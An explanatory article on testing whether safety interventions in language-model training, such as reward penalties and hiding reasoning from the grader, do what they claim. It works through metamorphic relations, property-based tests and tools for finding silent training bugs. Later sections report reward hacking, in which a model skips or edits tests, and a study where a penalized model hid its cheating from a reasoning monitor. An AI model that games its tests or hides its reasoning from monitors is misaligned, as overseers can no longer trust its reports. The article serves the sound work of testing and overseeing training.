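# Testing whether a safety intervention in training does what it claims

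## Why a finished training run does not show whether the intervention worked

A safety intervention in training is a change developers make to an AI model's data, reward, loss or updates to make the trained model safer. Each intervention comes with a claim about what it changes, in which direction, and what it leaves alone. Testing the intervention means finding out whether that claim is true, preferably before the live run, which is the expensive, full-scale training run. Software engineers use metamorphic testing and property-based testing to check programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, and both methods suit this problem. Little published work explicitly applies either method to safety interventions. The closest evidence comes from engineers who look for faults in ordinary training code.

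### Training after pretraining

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Training Overview*, the usual first stage of post-training works from examples. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the training code computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives those responses a low probability. The code then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. An optimizer moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is called an update, and a training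 run consists of a great many updates.

Later stages use reinforcement learning, which needs no model answers to copy. One round of it goes as follows:

1. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, receives a prompt and samples one or more responses.
2. A reward function gives each response a number.
3. The training code turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than expected.
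4. The code builds a loss whose gradient step makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The optimizer updates the weights, and the changed policy goes on to the next prompts.

In the older form of this method, the reward comes from a second neural network that developers have trained on human preferences. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the program as extracting the final answer and comparing it with a reference, or running the model's code against unit tests.

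Chasing reward can carry the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as, so many recipes add a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the current policy π with a reference policy π_ref, a fixed earlier version of the same model, and the policy then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

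The divergence is the average of log π(response) − log π_ref(response) over responses sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and according to Lambert, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The value of β varies a good deal. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used open-source training library, includes one example configuration with β at 0.001 and another with β at zero, which removes the penalty.

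### Group-relative advantage

A popular way to obtain advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older algorithms trained an extra network, the value model, to predict how well a response would do. GRPO, as *FAPO* (2025) summarizes it, does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

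Suppose a group has four responses to a programming task, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Responses A and B pass, while C and D fail. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1 and C and D each get −1. The GRPO loss in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, so the update pushes up the probability of every token in A and B and pushes down the probability of every token in C and D.

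The reward affects training only through differences in reward within the group. If all four responses pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) links this weakness to the collapse of some runs that penalize long answers.

### Interventions, and two ways for one to fail

Safety interventions act at different points of this loop. Three typical ones are:

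- a penalty, where the training code subtracts an amount from the reward whenever a monitor flags a response;
- a masked input, where the grader sees the final answer but not the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it;
- a special training prompt, where the code adds an instruction during training and drops it afterwards, in the hope that an unwanted behavior stays tied to the instruction.

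An implementation error is a mistake that keeps the code from doing what its author intended. For example, the mask might leave part of the chain of thought visible, or a reward might have the wrong sign, as happened to OpenAI researchers in 2019. With a conceptual error, the code works as intended, but the claimed effect does not occur or occurs for a different reason than the one stated.

The four responses are enough to show both. Suppose response B passes the tests by editing them, and the developer adds a penalty of 0.5 for doing so. The intervention's strength is 0.5, and its gate is the rule that picks out B. The table gives the advantages for three versions of the code. Its numbers are a worked example, not results from a training run.

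| Response | No penalty: reward | Advantage | Penalty on B: reward | Advantage | Penalty on all by mistake: reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, solves the task | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.51 | 0.5 | +1.00 |
| B, edits the tests | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.5 | +1.00 |
| C, fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| D, fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.5 | −1.00 |

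In the version with the penalty on all four, the gate is broken, which is an implementation error. The logs would record a penalty and a lower average reward, but the advantages are exactly the same as without the penalty, because subtracting the same amount from every reward also lowers the mean by that amount. In the version with the penalty on B alone, the code is correct, but B's advantage is still positive, so the update still reinforces the edited tests, only less than before. B's advantage turns negative only when the penalty exceeds two thirds. If the claim was that the penalty makes the model avoid editing tests, this group does not support it, and the problem is conceptual.

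The distinction between implementation and conceptual errors matters in practice because debugging can fix only implementation errors. Once the code is corrected, the idea is worth testing again.

### Why faults stay hidden

A mistake of either kind usually does not make the run fail. A falling loss shows that the optimizer is reducing whatever quantity the code computes, even if it is the wrong one.

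The best measurements of this come from *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper describing a system that checks each part of a training run against a trusted reference. The system found 61 problems across five newly released models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning they raised no error and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the system's own checks for stable training.

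While loading the model gpt-oss-20b, the conversion code transposed weight matrices in all 32 of its expert subnetworks. The matrices were square, so checking their shape could not detect the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed because the stability checks did not test the value of the loss. In another run, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value because of rounding, while the loss looked normal. A third fault most closely resembles a faulty safety intervention. In the training of GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask that selects which tokens count toward the loss left out the token that ends a reply. The model still trained as usual on everything else in the conversation, but it got no training in when to stop.

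Waiting longer for symptoms does not help much. *TTrace* (2025) shows a case in which a faulty program's loss curve stayed close to a correct one's for about 4,000 iterations. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, discusses a bug in the TRL library's GRPO code. Under one setting, a correction to the KL term used an average over the whole response instead of each token's own ratio. A contributor noticed the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj states that affected runs had healthy curves but gives no measurements of them, so the case is good evidence that such bugs get into widely used libraries but weaker evidence about their effects.

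Quick generic checks are of limited help. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 of them on a single batch of data, such as whether every trainable weight receives a gradient and whether one sample's output depends on another's. On 191 models not used in its development, the library detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys injected. But few real bugs were of a kind such a tool could detect: 3 of 28 reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 silent training errors from another collection. A generic check also can't test whether an intervention does what it claims. It can confirm that a penalty term sends a gradient to the weights, but not that the gradient is right, because that depends on what the penalty is for.

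All of these faults occur in ordinary training. Safety interventions are harder to judge because a good safety score can have many causes. Suppose the share of responses that edit the tests falls from 12% to 2% during a run that includes the penalty being tested. The same run may also include a KL penalty that pulls the model back toward a reference policy that seldom edited tests, new examples of honest programming, and harder tasks on which editing the tests does not increase reward. Lambert describes leading models by 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and some recent recipes train separate specialist models and merge their skills at the end. Any of these influences might have lowered the share to 2% without the penalty being tested.

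The score can also improve because the model has learned to exploit the measurement. A programmatic reward is software, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) stresses, and training teaches the model to exploit its bugs. In controlled local experiments with realistic bugs, simple search or optimization reliably found wrong responses that scored well. *Checking the Checkers*, which compares 58 studies, concludes that training outcomes depend less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can exploit the errors. A monitor with one rare blind spot could therefore report a nearly perfect record by the end of a run if the model learns to exploit that blind spot.

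### The test oracle problem

These problems are more than a nuisance because developers have no correct model to compare with the finished one. Training is the only way to obtain the final weights, and a second run is not a reliable reference either. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points even though they used the same seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

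Software testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle, and the difficulty of testing without one is called the test oracle problem. Wen and colleagues address it by comparing a framework's training code with the official release of the model. Where no independent implementation exists, as with one of their five models, the check of the model's layers gives no result. For a new safety intervention, the only implementation is usually the one under test. Its author can recompute a small part by hand, such as a reward or a single advantage, but not the behavior of the trained model.

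### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing can find errors in a program without the tester knowing the correct output, by checking how the outputs for related inputs compare. For example, few people know the sine of 1.234, so they can't easily tell whether a program has computed it correctly. But sin x and sin(π − x) are equal for every x, so a tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, which is about 1.908, and compare the outputs. If the programmer used the crude approximation x − x³/6, the program returns 0.921 for the first input and 0.751 for the second. The outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

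The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. They observed that testers throw away tests that reveal no error, and proposed building new tests from them. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest, but if the connections run both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. They planted an error in the line that updates distances, and the reversed query exposed it. They noted that this comparison is useless in a network with one-way connections. A tester has to work out what must hold between two runs from what the program is for.

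A metamorphic relation, or relation for short, is the general form of such a comparison. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it for a function f as a condition R on two or more inputs and their outputs,

R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2,

that must hold if the program is correct. The tester picks one or more source inputs, transforms them into follow-up inputs, runs the program on all of them and checks R. Their survey covers 93 studies in two groups, those that test language models in this way and those that use language models to automate the testing. An intervention in training falls outside both descriptions, but the definition carries over. The input x becomes a training set-up, with its data, starting weights, seed, strength and gate, and f(x) is whatever the developer measures: a reward,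 a gradient, or the behavior of a trained model. A relation then states how the outputs of related runs must compare if the claim about the intervention is true. A "run" here may be as small as one call to the reward function.

### Property-based testing

The second method generates the test inputs. In ordinary testing, programmers write a few cases by hand, usually the ones they had in mind when writing the code. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell that instead takes a general property, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the list". A small program called a generator produces random inputs of the right kind, and QuickCheck tests the property on 100 of them by default. If the property fails, QuickCheck prints the input that broke it.

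Random inputs are often large and messy, so modern tools shrink the ones that fail. They remove list elements and move numbers toward zero, looking for smaller cases that also fail, until they can simplify no further. The 2000 paper describes shrinking as an extension by a user, Andy Gill. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) calls it one of the method's most useful features, because every part of the remaining case bears on the failure.

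*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes property-style checks that detect stagnating, diverging and vanishing quantities during neural-network training. One such check is that the loss should keep decreasing until it converges. Any healthy run should pass these checks, whatever its developers were trying to achieve, so testing a claim about an intervention requires a property derived from that claim. A metamorphic relation can serve as such a property, with a generator producing the source inputs and a transformation producing the follow-ups. Hughes treats metamorphic properties as one of five ways to write a specification, under the motto "Related calls return related results."

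The group-relative advantage is a small example of using the two together. Its formula implies that adding the same number to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, and that shuffling the responses shuffles the advantages in the same way. A generator can produce thousands of random groups in seconds, and the test compares each group's advantages with those of its altered copy, allowing for rounding, so nobody has to compute the correct advantages. The generator may eventually draw a group whose rewards are all equal. The standard deviation is then zero, and code that doesn't handle this case divides zero by zero. Shrinking reduces a failing group of sixteen rewards to something like two zeros.

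Whether the test ever draws a group with all rewards equal depends on the generator. If rewards are random decimals, ties almost never occur, but if each of four rewards is 0 or 1 with equal chance, all four match in one group in eight. Hughes makes the same point about bugs that appear only when certain values coincide. Claessen and Hughes had already learned this when a program passed every property and they found that over 95% of the test cases were trivial.

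### What a broken relation shows, and what an intact one does not

A relation is a necessary condition for the claim to be true, so if the relation fails, something is wrong, though not necessarily in the code. In one of their case studies, Claessen and Hughes found no errors in the program but several in the properties they had written for it. Hughes gives the example of a data structure that stores values under keys. The property was that the order of two insertions makes no difference. It failed because when both insertions use the same key, the later value correctly replaces the earlier one. With a safety intervention, a failed relation may therefore point to an implementation error, a conceptual error, or a relation that the claim does not actually imply.

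A relation that holds proves much less than one that fails. A program that returns twice the sine of every number satisfies sin x = sin(π − x). Hughes points out that a function meant to reverse a list, but which returns it unchanged, still passes the test that reversing twice gives back the original list. Checking several different relations works better than checking one. Hughes put eight bugs into versions of a small program, and at least one metamorphic property caught each bug, although individual properties, including some that looked strong, missed bugs they were expected to find. Even a set of relations can all miss the same bug. Code that gave every response an advantage of zero would satisfy all three relations for the group-relative advantage, and the reward would never change the model.

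## Writing the claim as relations and choosing where to test each one

The relations for the group-relative advantage came straight from its formula. A safety intervention usually starts as a sentence of prose, such as "the penalty discourages the model from editing tests", which is too vague to derive relations from until the developer makes it more precise.

### From a sentence to a list of checks

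The work takes four steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence that covers what the intervention changes, in which direction, and what it leaves alone.
2. List the knobs, meaning the settings a tester can turn between one run and the next. Most interventions have five: strength, sign, gate, content (what the intervention penalizes, rewards or inserts) and data.
3. Write down what turning each knob must change and what it must not change.
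4. Rewrite each of those statements as a comparison that could come out false.

The penalty on editing tests can serve as the example again. In the earlier version a single rule picked out the offending response. It is more useful to split that rule into a gate, which depends on the prompt x, and a harm score, which depends on the response y:

r′ = r − λ · g(x) · h(y).

Here r is the ordinary task reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. The gate g(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is open on tasks where the model can reach the test files. The harm score h(y) is zero or more and measures how much the response interferes with the tests. The claim is that on tasks where the model can reach the tests, the penalty lowers a response's reward in proportion to how much the response interferes with them, and that the penalty changes no other reward. This penalty is a worked example, not a published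 intervention, and the numbers that follow are calculated from its formula.

| Knob | Turning it must change | Turning it must not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength λ | The reward of interfering responses on open-gate tasks | Any other reward |
| Sign of λ | The direction of that change | Its size |
| Gate g | Whether the harm score counts | The task reward and the harm score |
| Content h | Which responses lose reward | Rewards on closed-gate tasks |
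| Data | Which prompts and responses the run contains | The reward of any particular response |

The fourth step exposes vague claims. "The penalty discourages interference" cannot be tested until someone decides which two numbers to compare. A testable version is that if two responses to an open-gate task earn the same task reward, the one with the higher harm score gets the lower r′.

### Five relations for the gated penalty

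If a response has r = 1 and h = 0.8 on a task with an open gate (g = 1), and λ = 0.5, then the penalty is 0.4 and r′ is 0.6.

At zero strength, the formula gives the ordinary reward, so r′ must be 1. The test can require exact equality because subtracting zero causes no rounding. In Python, using `strength or 0.5` to supply a default gives 0.5 when the strength is 0, since Python treats zero as false. The code then returns 0.6 and the test fails. Without the test, the developer's "no penalty" run would contain the penalty, which would spoil the most important comparison. The test also fails if the harm scorer returns "not a number" for an empty response, because zero times that value is still not a number.

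With the gate closed, the harm score must have no effect, so harm scores of 0.8 and 50 must both give r′ = 1. The absurdly large score is the better test. If a bug leaves the gate at 0.01 instead of 0, a score of 0.8 lowers r′ by 0.004, which could be mistaken for rounding error, while a score of 50 lowers it by 0.25.

Raising the strength must never raise the reward. For λ₂ > λ₁,

r′(λ₂) − r′(λ₁) = −(λ₂ − λ₁) · g · h,

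which cannot be positive while g and h are at least zero. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 takes r′ from 0.6 down to 0.2. If the code has a plus where the minus should be, r′ goes from 1.4 up to 1.8. The relation also fails when someone connects a monitor that returns log probabilities. The log of 10% is about −2.3, so a response with that "harm score" would earn 2.15. Code that ignores λ altogether satisfies the relation as stated, so the tester should also require r′ to fall strictly whenever g and h are both above zero.

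Opposite strengths must cancel:

r′(λ) + r′(−λ) = 2r.

In the example, 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. A negative strength would reward interference, so few developers would want it in a live run, but calling the function with one as a test is harmless. The test exposes code that silently limits rewards to the range from 0 to 1, because such code returns 0.6 and 1, which add up to 1.6. At ordinary strengths, the limit also removes the penalty for a response that fails the task and interferes with the tests, which should get −0.4 but gets 0.

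The fifth relation concerns a whole group of responses to one prompt. A mean-centred advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without the division by the standard deviation. As with the broken gate that penalized all four responses, subtracting the same amount c from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged:

(rᵢ − c) − (mean − c) = rᵢ − mean.

If all four responses have a harm score of 0.8, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, and the advantages stay at +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

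This relation can catch a mistake that the other four miss. Suppose the code computes r · (1 − λ·g·h), which takes a percentage off the reward instead of a fixed amount. When r = 1, the result is the same as from the correct code, so a tester who tries only successful responses won't notice the mistake. In the group, however, the rewards become 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, and the advantages shrink to ±0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation would hide the mistake again, since 0.3 ÷ 0.3 is 1, the same advantage as without any penalty. That division can also cancel the effect of some strength settings entirely, so the tester should compare advantages before it.

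### A penalty that every response shares

The fifth relation is good news about the code and possibly bad news about the idea. All responses in a group answer the same prompt, so they share one gate value. Writing A for the mean-centred advantage without the penalty and A′ for the advantage with it,

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ − λ · g · (hᵢ − mean of h in the group).

Only the difference between a response's harm score and the group's average affects the update. If the model interferes with the tests to the same degree in every response, the penalty has no effect, however large λ is. The code is correct, so the error is conceptual, and it occurs when the bad behavior is most common. The same problem arises when the harm score depends mostly on the prompt, as when a monitor flags every response to a task that mentions test files.

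The penalty starts to affect the update once a single response behaves differently from the others. If the first three responses have harm scores of 0.8 and the fourth has a score of 0, the advantages become +0.4, +0.4, −0.6 and −0.2. The fourth response's advantage rises by 0.3, although it failed the task. The advantages of the two successful cheats fall by only 0.1 each and stay positive, so the update still reinforces them.

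How much of this applies depends on the training algorithm. RLHF Book's lecture gives code for two other baselines. One subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and a shared penalty cancels there as well. The other is for the older algorithm REINFORCE and subtracts the average reward over the whole batch. Suppose the batch contains the group of four interfering responses and one group of four innocent ones. The shared penalty of 0.4 lowers the batch average by 0.2, so each interfering response loses 0.2 of advantage and each innocent one gains 0.2. With that baseline, the penalty discourages interference. A developer who changes the algorithm therefore has to derive the group relation again.

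### Families of relations

Most useful relations belong to one of a few families. The implementation errors in the table can show up in a single reward or gradient, while most of the conceptual errors show up only when the tester measures how trained models behave.

| Family | Example for the gated penalty | Implementation errors it can reveal | Conceptual errors it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
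| Invariance | With the gate closed, changing h leaves r′ alone | Inverted or leaking gate; gate values matched to the wrong prompts | The harm score reacts to something irrelevant, such as length |
| Zero strength | λ = 0 gives the ordinary reward | A default that replaces zero; leftover side effects | The safety score improves at λ = 0 too, so the penalty is not the cause |
| Sign reversal | r′(λ) + r′(−λ) = 2r | Hidden limits on the reward; an absolute value around λ | Behavior moves the same way under both signs |
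| Monotonicity | Raising λ never raises r′ | Wrong sign; negative harm scores | More strength brings more interference, for instance of a kind the monitor misses |
| Placebo | Shuffling harm scores among responses removes the benefit | The harm score never reaches the update | The benefit comes from lower or noisier rewards in general |
| Equivalence of two computations | Scoring a batch at once and one response at a time gives equal rewards | Wrong masks, averages or order of operations | Hardly any, since both computations share the same idea |

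The equivalence family can find discrepancies that the others cannot. The RLHF Book lecture gives the group-relative advantage both as a formula and as code. The formula's standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, G, while the code calls PyTorch's standard-deviation function, which by default divides by G − 1. For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives advantages of ±1 and the code gives about ±0.87. Both versions satisfy the relations about adding a constant and shuffling the responses, so only a direct comparison shows the difference. The code adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so the penalty does not shrink along with the advantages, and the discrepancy has a small effect on training.

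Sorting relations into families goes back to work on much simpler learning programs. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), a Columbia University report by Murphy and coworkers, classified relations for programs that learn from data. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, lists the six classes:

- additive: add a constant to the numerical values;
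- multiplicative: multiply them by a constant;
- permutative: change the order of the elements;
- invertive: reverse their order;
- inclusive: add an element;
- exclusive: remove an element.

A class describes only the change to the input, and the tester still has to work out the effect on the output. For example, reordering a list of numbers leaves its standard deviation unchanged, and doubling every number doubles the standard deviation.

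This early work is closer to testing interventions than most of what followed, because it tested the training program, which takes in a training set and produces a learned model. When the researchers shuffled the training data of SVM-Light, a program that learns to classify or rank, the result changed, although in theory the order should not matter. This happened because SVM-Light saves time by optimizing on subsets of the data, merging the results and stopping once the improvement becomes small. In PAYL, a program that looks for unusual network traffic, the relations uncovered two defects, one of them a missing alert. Gao, in *Presentation of Three Metaphoric Testing papers*, adds the case of MartiRank, which learns to rank devices. It failed when the testers multiplied all the data by −1, which led them to a bug. Gao also summarizes a later study in which researchers planted errors in classification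 programs. Some of the faulty programs still scored well in cross-validation, the usual test of accuracy on held-out data. The metamorphic tests caught some of the planted errors but not all.

The six classes also serve as a checklist for finding more relations. If the code for the gated penalty squares the harm score by mistake, all five relations still hold, but a multiplicative relation fails. Doubling the score from 0.8 to 1.6 should double the penalty from 0.4 to 0.8, but the faulty code raises it from 0.32 to 1.28. The inclusive class gives another check, which is that adding a fifth response to a group may change the advantages of the other four but must not change their rewards.

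### Writing relations down as specifications

Relations scattered through test scripts are hard to review. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduced NOMOS, a language for stating them as k-safety properties. Checking a k-safety property requires looking at k executions together. For example, "a person with no income should not get a loan" can be checked with one execution, while "a person who is refused a loan should still be refused if their income falls" needs two.

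A NOMOS specification has three parts: conditions on the inputs, marked `requires`; ordinary Python code that runs the model; and conditions on the outputs, marked `ensures`. A tool turns the specification into a program that generates inputs, discards those that violate a `requires` line, and records each case where an `ensures` line fails. In simplified notation of the same style, the closed-gate relation would be:

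```
input x, y
requires gate(x) == 0
ensures penalized_reward(x, y) == task_reward(x, y)
```

The `requires` line makes the author state when the relation applies. It also shows that the generator must produce gates of exactly zero on purpose, since random decimals would equal zero as rarely as they produce tied rewards.

One example in the 2022 paper tests a relation across twenty executions of a policy trained to land a spacecraft in a simulator with random engine behavior. The policy plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier one, with the ground further below the craft. The test passes if the policy lands successfully at least as many times from the easier start. Each pair of games shares a seed, so that bad luck cannot make the easier game harder. Comparisons between training runs with and without an intervention can take the same form.

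Christakis and colleagues found violations of 33 of the 52 properties they specified, counting a property once for each model they tested. They tested finished models against properties that users supply, so a violation shows only that a model departs from a user's expectation.

A further difficulty is that relations about language can raise false alarms. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the sentiment a program detects in a text, but few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations from the literature, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,297 groups of related inputs on three language models. False alarms remained a major challenge, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of language. The arithmetic of a reward function isn't ambiguous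 in this way, so it makes sense to test as much as possible there.

### From one function call to a small language model

A good rule is to test each relation at whichever level can show a failure with the least time and compute. The levels below the live run are a single function call, a single gradient, a toy model and a small language model.

Testing at the function call takes by far the least compute, because it needs no neural network and a generator can supply the values of r, λ, g and h. All five relations for the gated penalty are best tested here, along with the additions from the checklist. A failure at this level is also easy to trace, because only a few lines of code can be responsible.

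Even if the reward is correct, the update might not use it. The code might log r′ but compute the advantages from r, and every test of the reward function would still pass. To find this mistake, the tester takes a fixed batch in which harm scores differ within each group and computes the gradient at λ = 0 and at λ = 0.5. The two gradients must differ, unless every gate is closed, in which case they must be the same. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and no training.

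The RLHF Book lecture lists silent bugs that this level can catch. Some implementations attach the reward to the wrong token, some include the prompt's tokens in the loss, and some train on padding, the filler tokens that make the responses in a batch equally long. Each bug suggests a relation to test. For example, replacing the padding with other tokens must leave the gradient unchanged.

Neither rewards nor single gradients show where training will end up. For that, a toy model small enough to solve exactly is often enough. Suppose a model has only two possible responses on an open-gate task. An honest attempt earns 0.7 on average, because it sometimes fails. Interfering with the tests earns 1 and has a harm score of 0.8. A single weight θ sets the probability p of interfering through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average reward is

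J = p · (1 − 0.8λ) + (1 − p) · 0.7,

and its derivative is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) · (0.3 − 0.8λ).

The sign depends only on λ. Training drives the probability of interference toward zero when λ is above 0.375 and toward one when it is below. At λ = 0.3, the reward function still satisfies every relation, but the model learns to interfere every time. The toy model therefore shows, without any training runs, that a developer using this value could correctly claim that the penalty lowers the reward for interfering, but not that it stops the behavior.

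The exact derivative can also be used to check the training code. At p = 0.12 and λ = 0.5 it is about −0.0106, and the gradients that the code computes from sampled responses should average to that value. If the code subtracts the mean reward of each group of four responses, each response's own reward makes up a quarter of that mean. The gradients should then average to three quarters of the exact derivative, which a tester could mistake for a bug.

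A toy model with two possible responses can't represent everything in the claim. It has no monitor with blind spots, and what it learns on one prompt can't spread to another. Testing those parts of the claim requires training a small language model, with separate runs for the penalty, for zero strength and for a placebo. These runs take hours of computing, and chance differences between seeds blur the results. The intervention can also pass without having had any effect, because a small model may be too weak to try editing the tests. The harm score is then always zero, and the penalty is never applied. So the tester should first confirm that the behavior occurs without the penalty.

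### The live run

A large run splits one model across many GPUs, and the code that does the splitting is itself a source of errors. To help catch them, one research tool, TTrace, checks the program before the live run begins, and another, TrainCheck, monitors the run in progress.

*TTrace* runs one training iteration of the distributed program and one of a simpler single-device version the developer trusts. Both start with the same weights and data, so their results should be equivalent. TTrace then reassembles the pieces from the GPUs and compares the tensors, the arrays of numbers inside the network: each part's inputs and outputs, the gradients and the updated weights. Even correct programs differ slightly, because they add numbers in a different order and round differently. To find out how much difference is normal, TTrace runs the trusted version twice, the second time with inputs altered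 by about one rounding error. In the two bugs the paper plots, the faulty tensors were off by roughly a hundred times the size of a rounding error. If an early error spreads through the whole network, TTrace can feed each part the same fresh input in both programs to find where the error starts.

TTrace detected 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for distributed training, and its companion library TransformerEngine. Eleven were known bugs that the researchers reproduced, and three were new bugs confirmed by NVIDIA, which maintains both projects. One of the known bugs selected the wrong word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. TTrace found it in 54 seconds, while training the correct and buggy versions until their loss curves differed by 3% took 6 hours and 40 minutes.

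*Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, presents TrainCheck. Its main example is a bug from the 2022 training of the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. The developers split most layers across the GPUs, but each GPU kept its own copy of some small layers. The bug applied gradient clipping, a limit on the size of the gradient, to those small layers on the first GPU only. The copies drifted apart while loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice.

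TrainCheck learns its rules from working programs, such as a framework's official examples. It records their function calls and weight changes, then fits the records to templates like "these two values are always equal" or "this call always happens during that one". For each candidate rule, it searches for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it did not, and drops the rule if it finds none. The rule for the BLOOM bug, learned from a run on two GPUs, is that weights with the same name must be equal on different GPUs unless the framework has split them. When the researchers reproduced the bug, it first took effect in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

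Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one iteration of the cause taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and the size of the gradient found 2. TrainCheck also helped uncover 6 unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Of the two errors it missed, one made the program miscount its steps and stop early, and the other was in the code that saves the model. Its false positive rate stayed below 2% when it learned from five or six programs. An investigation can still involve reading many alarms, since one real bug came with 100, of which 48 were irrelevant.

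The study also supports testing at small scale. Every rule in it came from runs with at most 4 GPUs and 100 iterations. The BLOOM bug also did measurable damage in a small model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7% after 4,000. However, the researchers caution that many bugs appear only with a particular environment, data set or scale, so they also check the live run.

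TrainCheck has two practical limits when testing a new safety intervention. First, it can only learn rules that its example programs illustrate. Detecting one of the errors required rules about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialist subnetworks, and only 1 of the 15 available tutorials trained such a model. No tutorial contains a penalty that a developer has just invented, so the developer has to write its relations by hand. Second, TrainCheck stores a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of the tensor itself. Fingerprints show whether two tensors are equal but not which is larger, so they cannot be used to test monotonicity or sign reversal.

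Neither tool can check whether the objective was the right one. TTrace treats the single-device version as correct, and Jiang and colleagues restrict TrainCheck to violations of correctness, which excludes choices such as hyperparameters, the settings developers pick before training. Suppose a developer trains with the gated penalty at λ = 0.3, in a setting like the toy model's. The tensors on one GPU and on a thousand would agree, the copies of each layer would stay equal, and the optimizer would update the right weights in the right order. Both tools would pass the run even though the model would learn to interfere with the tests.

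## Checking that the reward depends only on what it should

On tasks where the gate is closed, the harm score must not affect the gated penalty. Many safety interventions rest on a similar claim that some particular factor does not affect the reward. An invariance test checks this directly by changing only that factor and recomputing the reward, which should stay the same. The tester can use episodes the model has already produced. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, actions and answer.

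The best-documented case is the policy of not grading the chain of thought, which both Anthropic and OpenAI try to follow. Write x for the prompt, c for the reasoning, and y for everything the model does outside its reasoning, such as editing files and giving an answer. The policy then implies

R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y)

for any two reasoning texts c and c′.

If two responses have identical actions and answers, the policy forbids rewarding them differently for their reasoning. Training can still change the reasoning when the relation holds. Reasoning that leads to a good answer becomes more probable because its tokens share the answer's advantage, and the policy permits this.

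### Why developers hide the reasoning from the grader

The main reason for the policy is that the reasoning is useful evidence, which grading can destroy. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied an advanced OpenAI model while it trained on programming tasks. They had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the episodes and look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The model in training had found two hacks that worked in nearly every task: exiting before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the test framework skip them. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions.

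The researchers then trained a less advanced model with a penalty whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. Early in training, this model was more capable than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. Later, it still cheated, though less often than the other model, and the monitor missed almost all of its cheating because the reasoning no longer mentioned it. In this experiment the monitor read only the reasoning, so a monitor that also reads the code might miss less. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended that developers avoid putting strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

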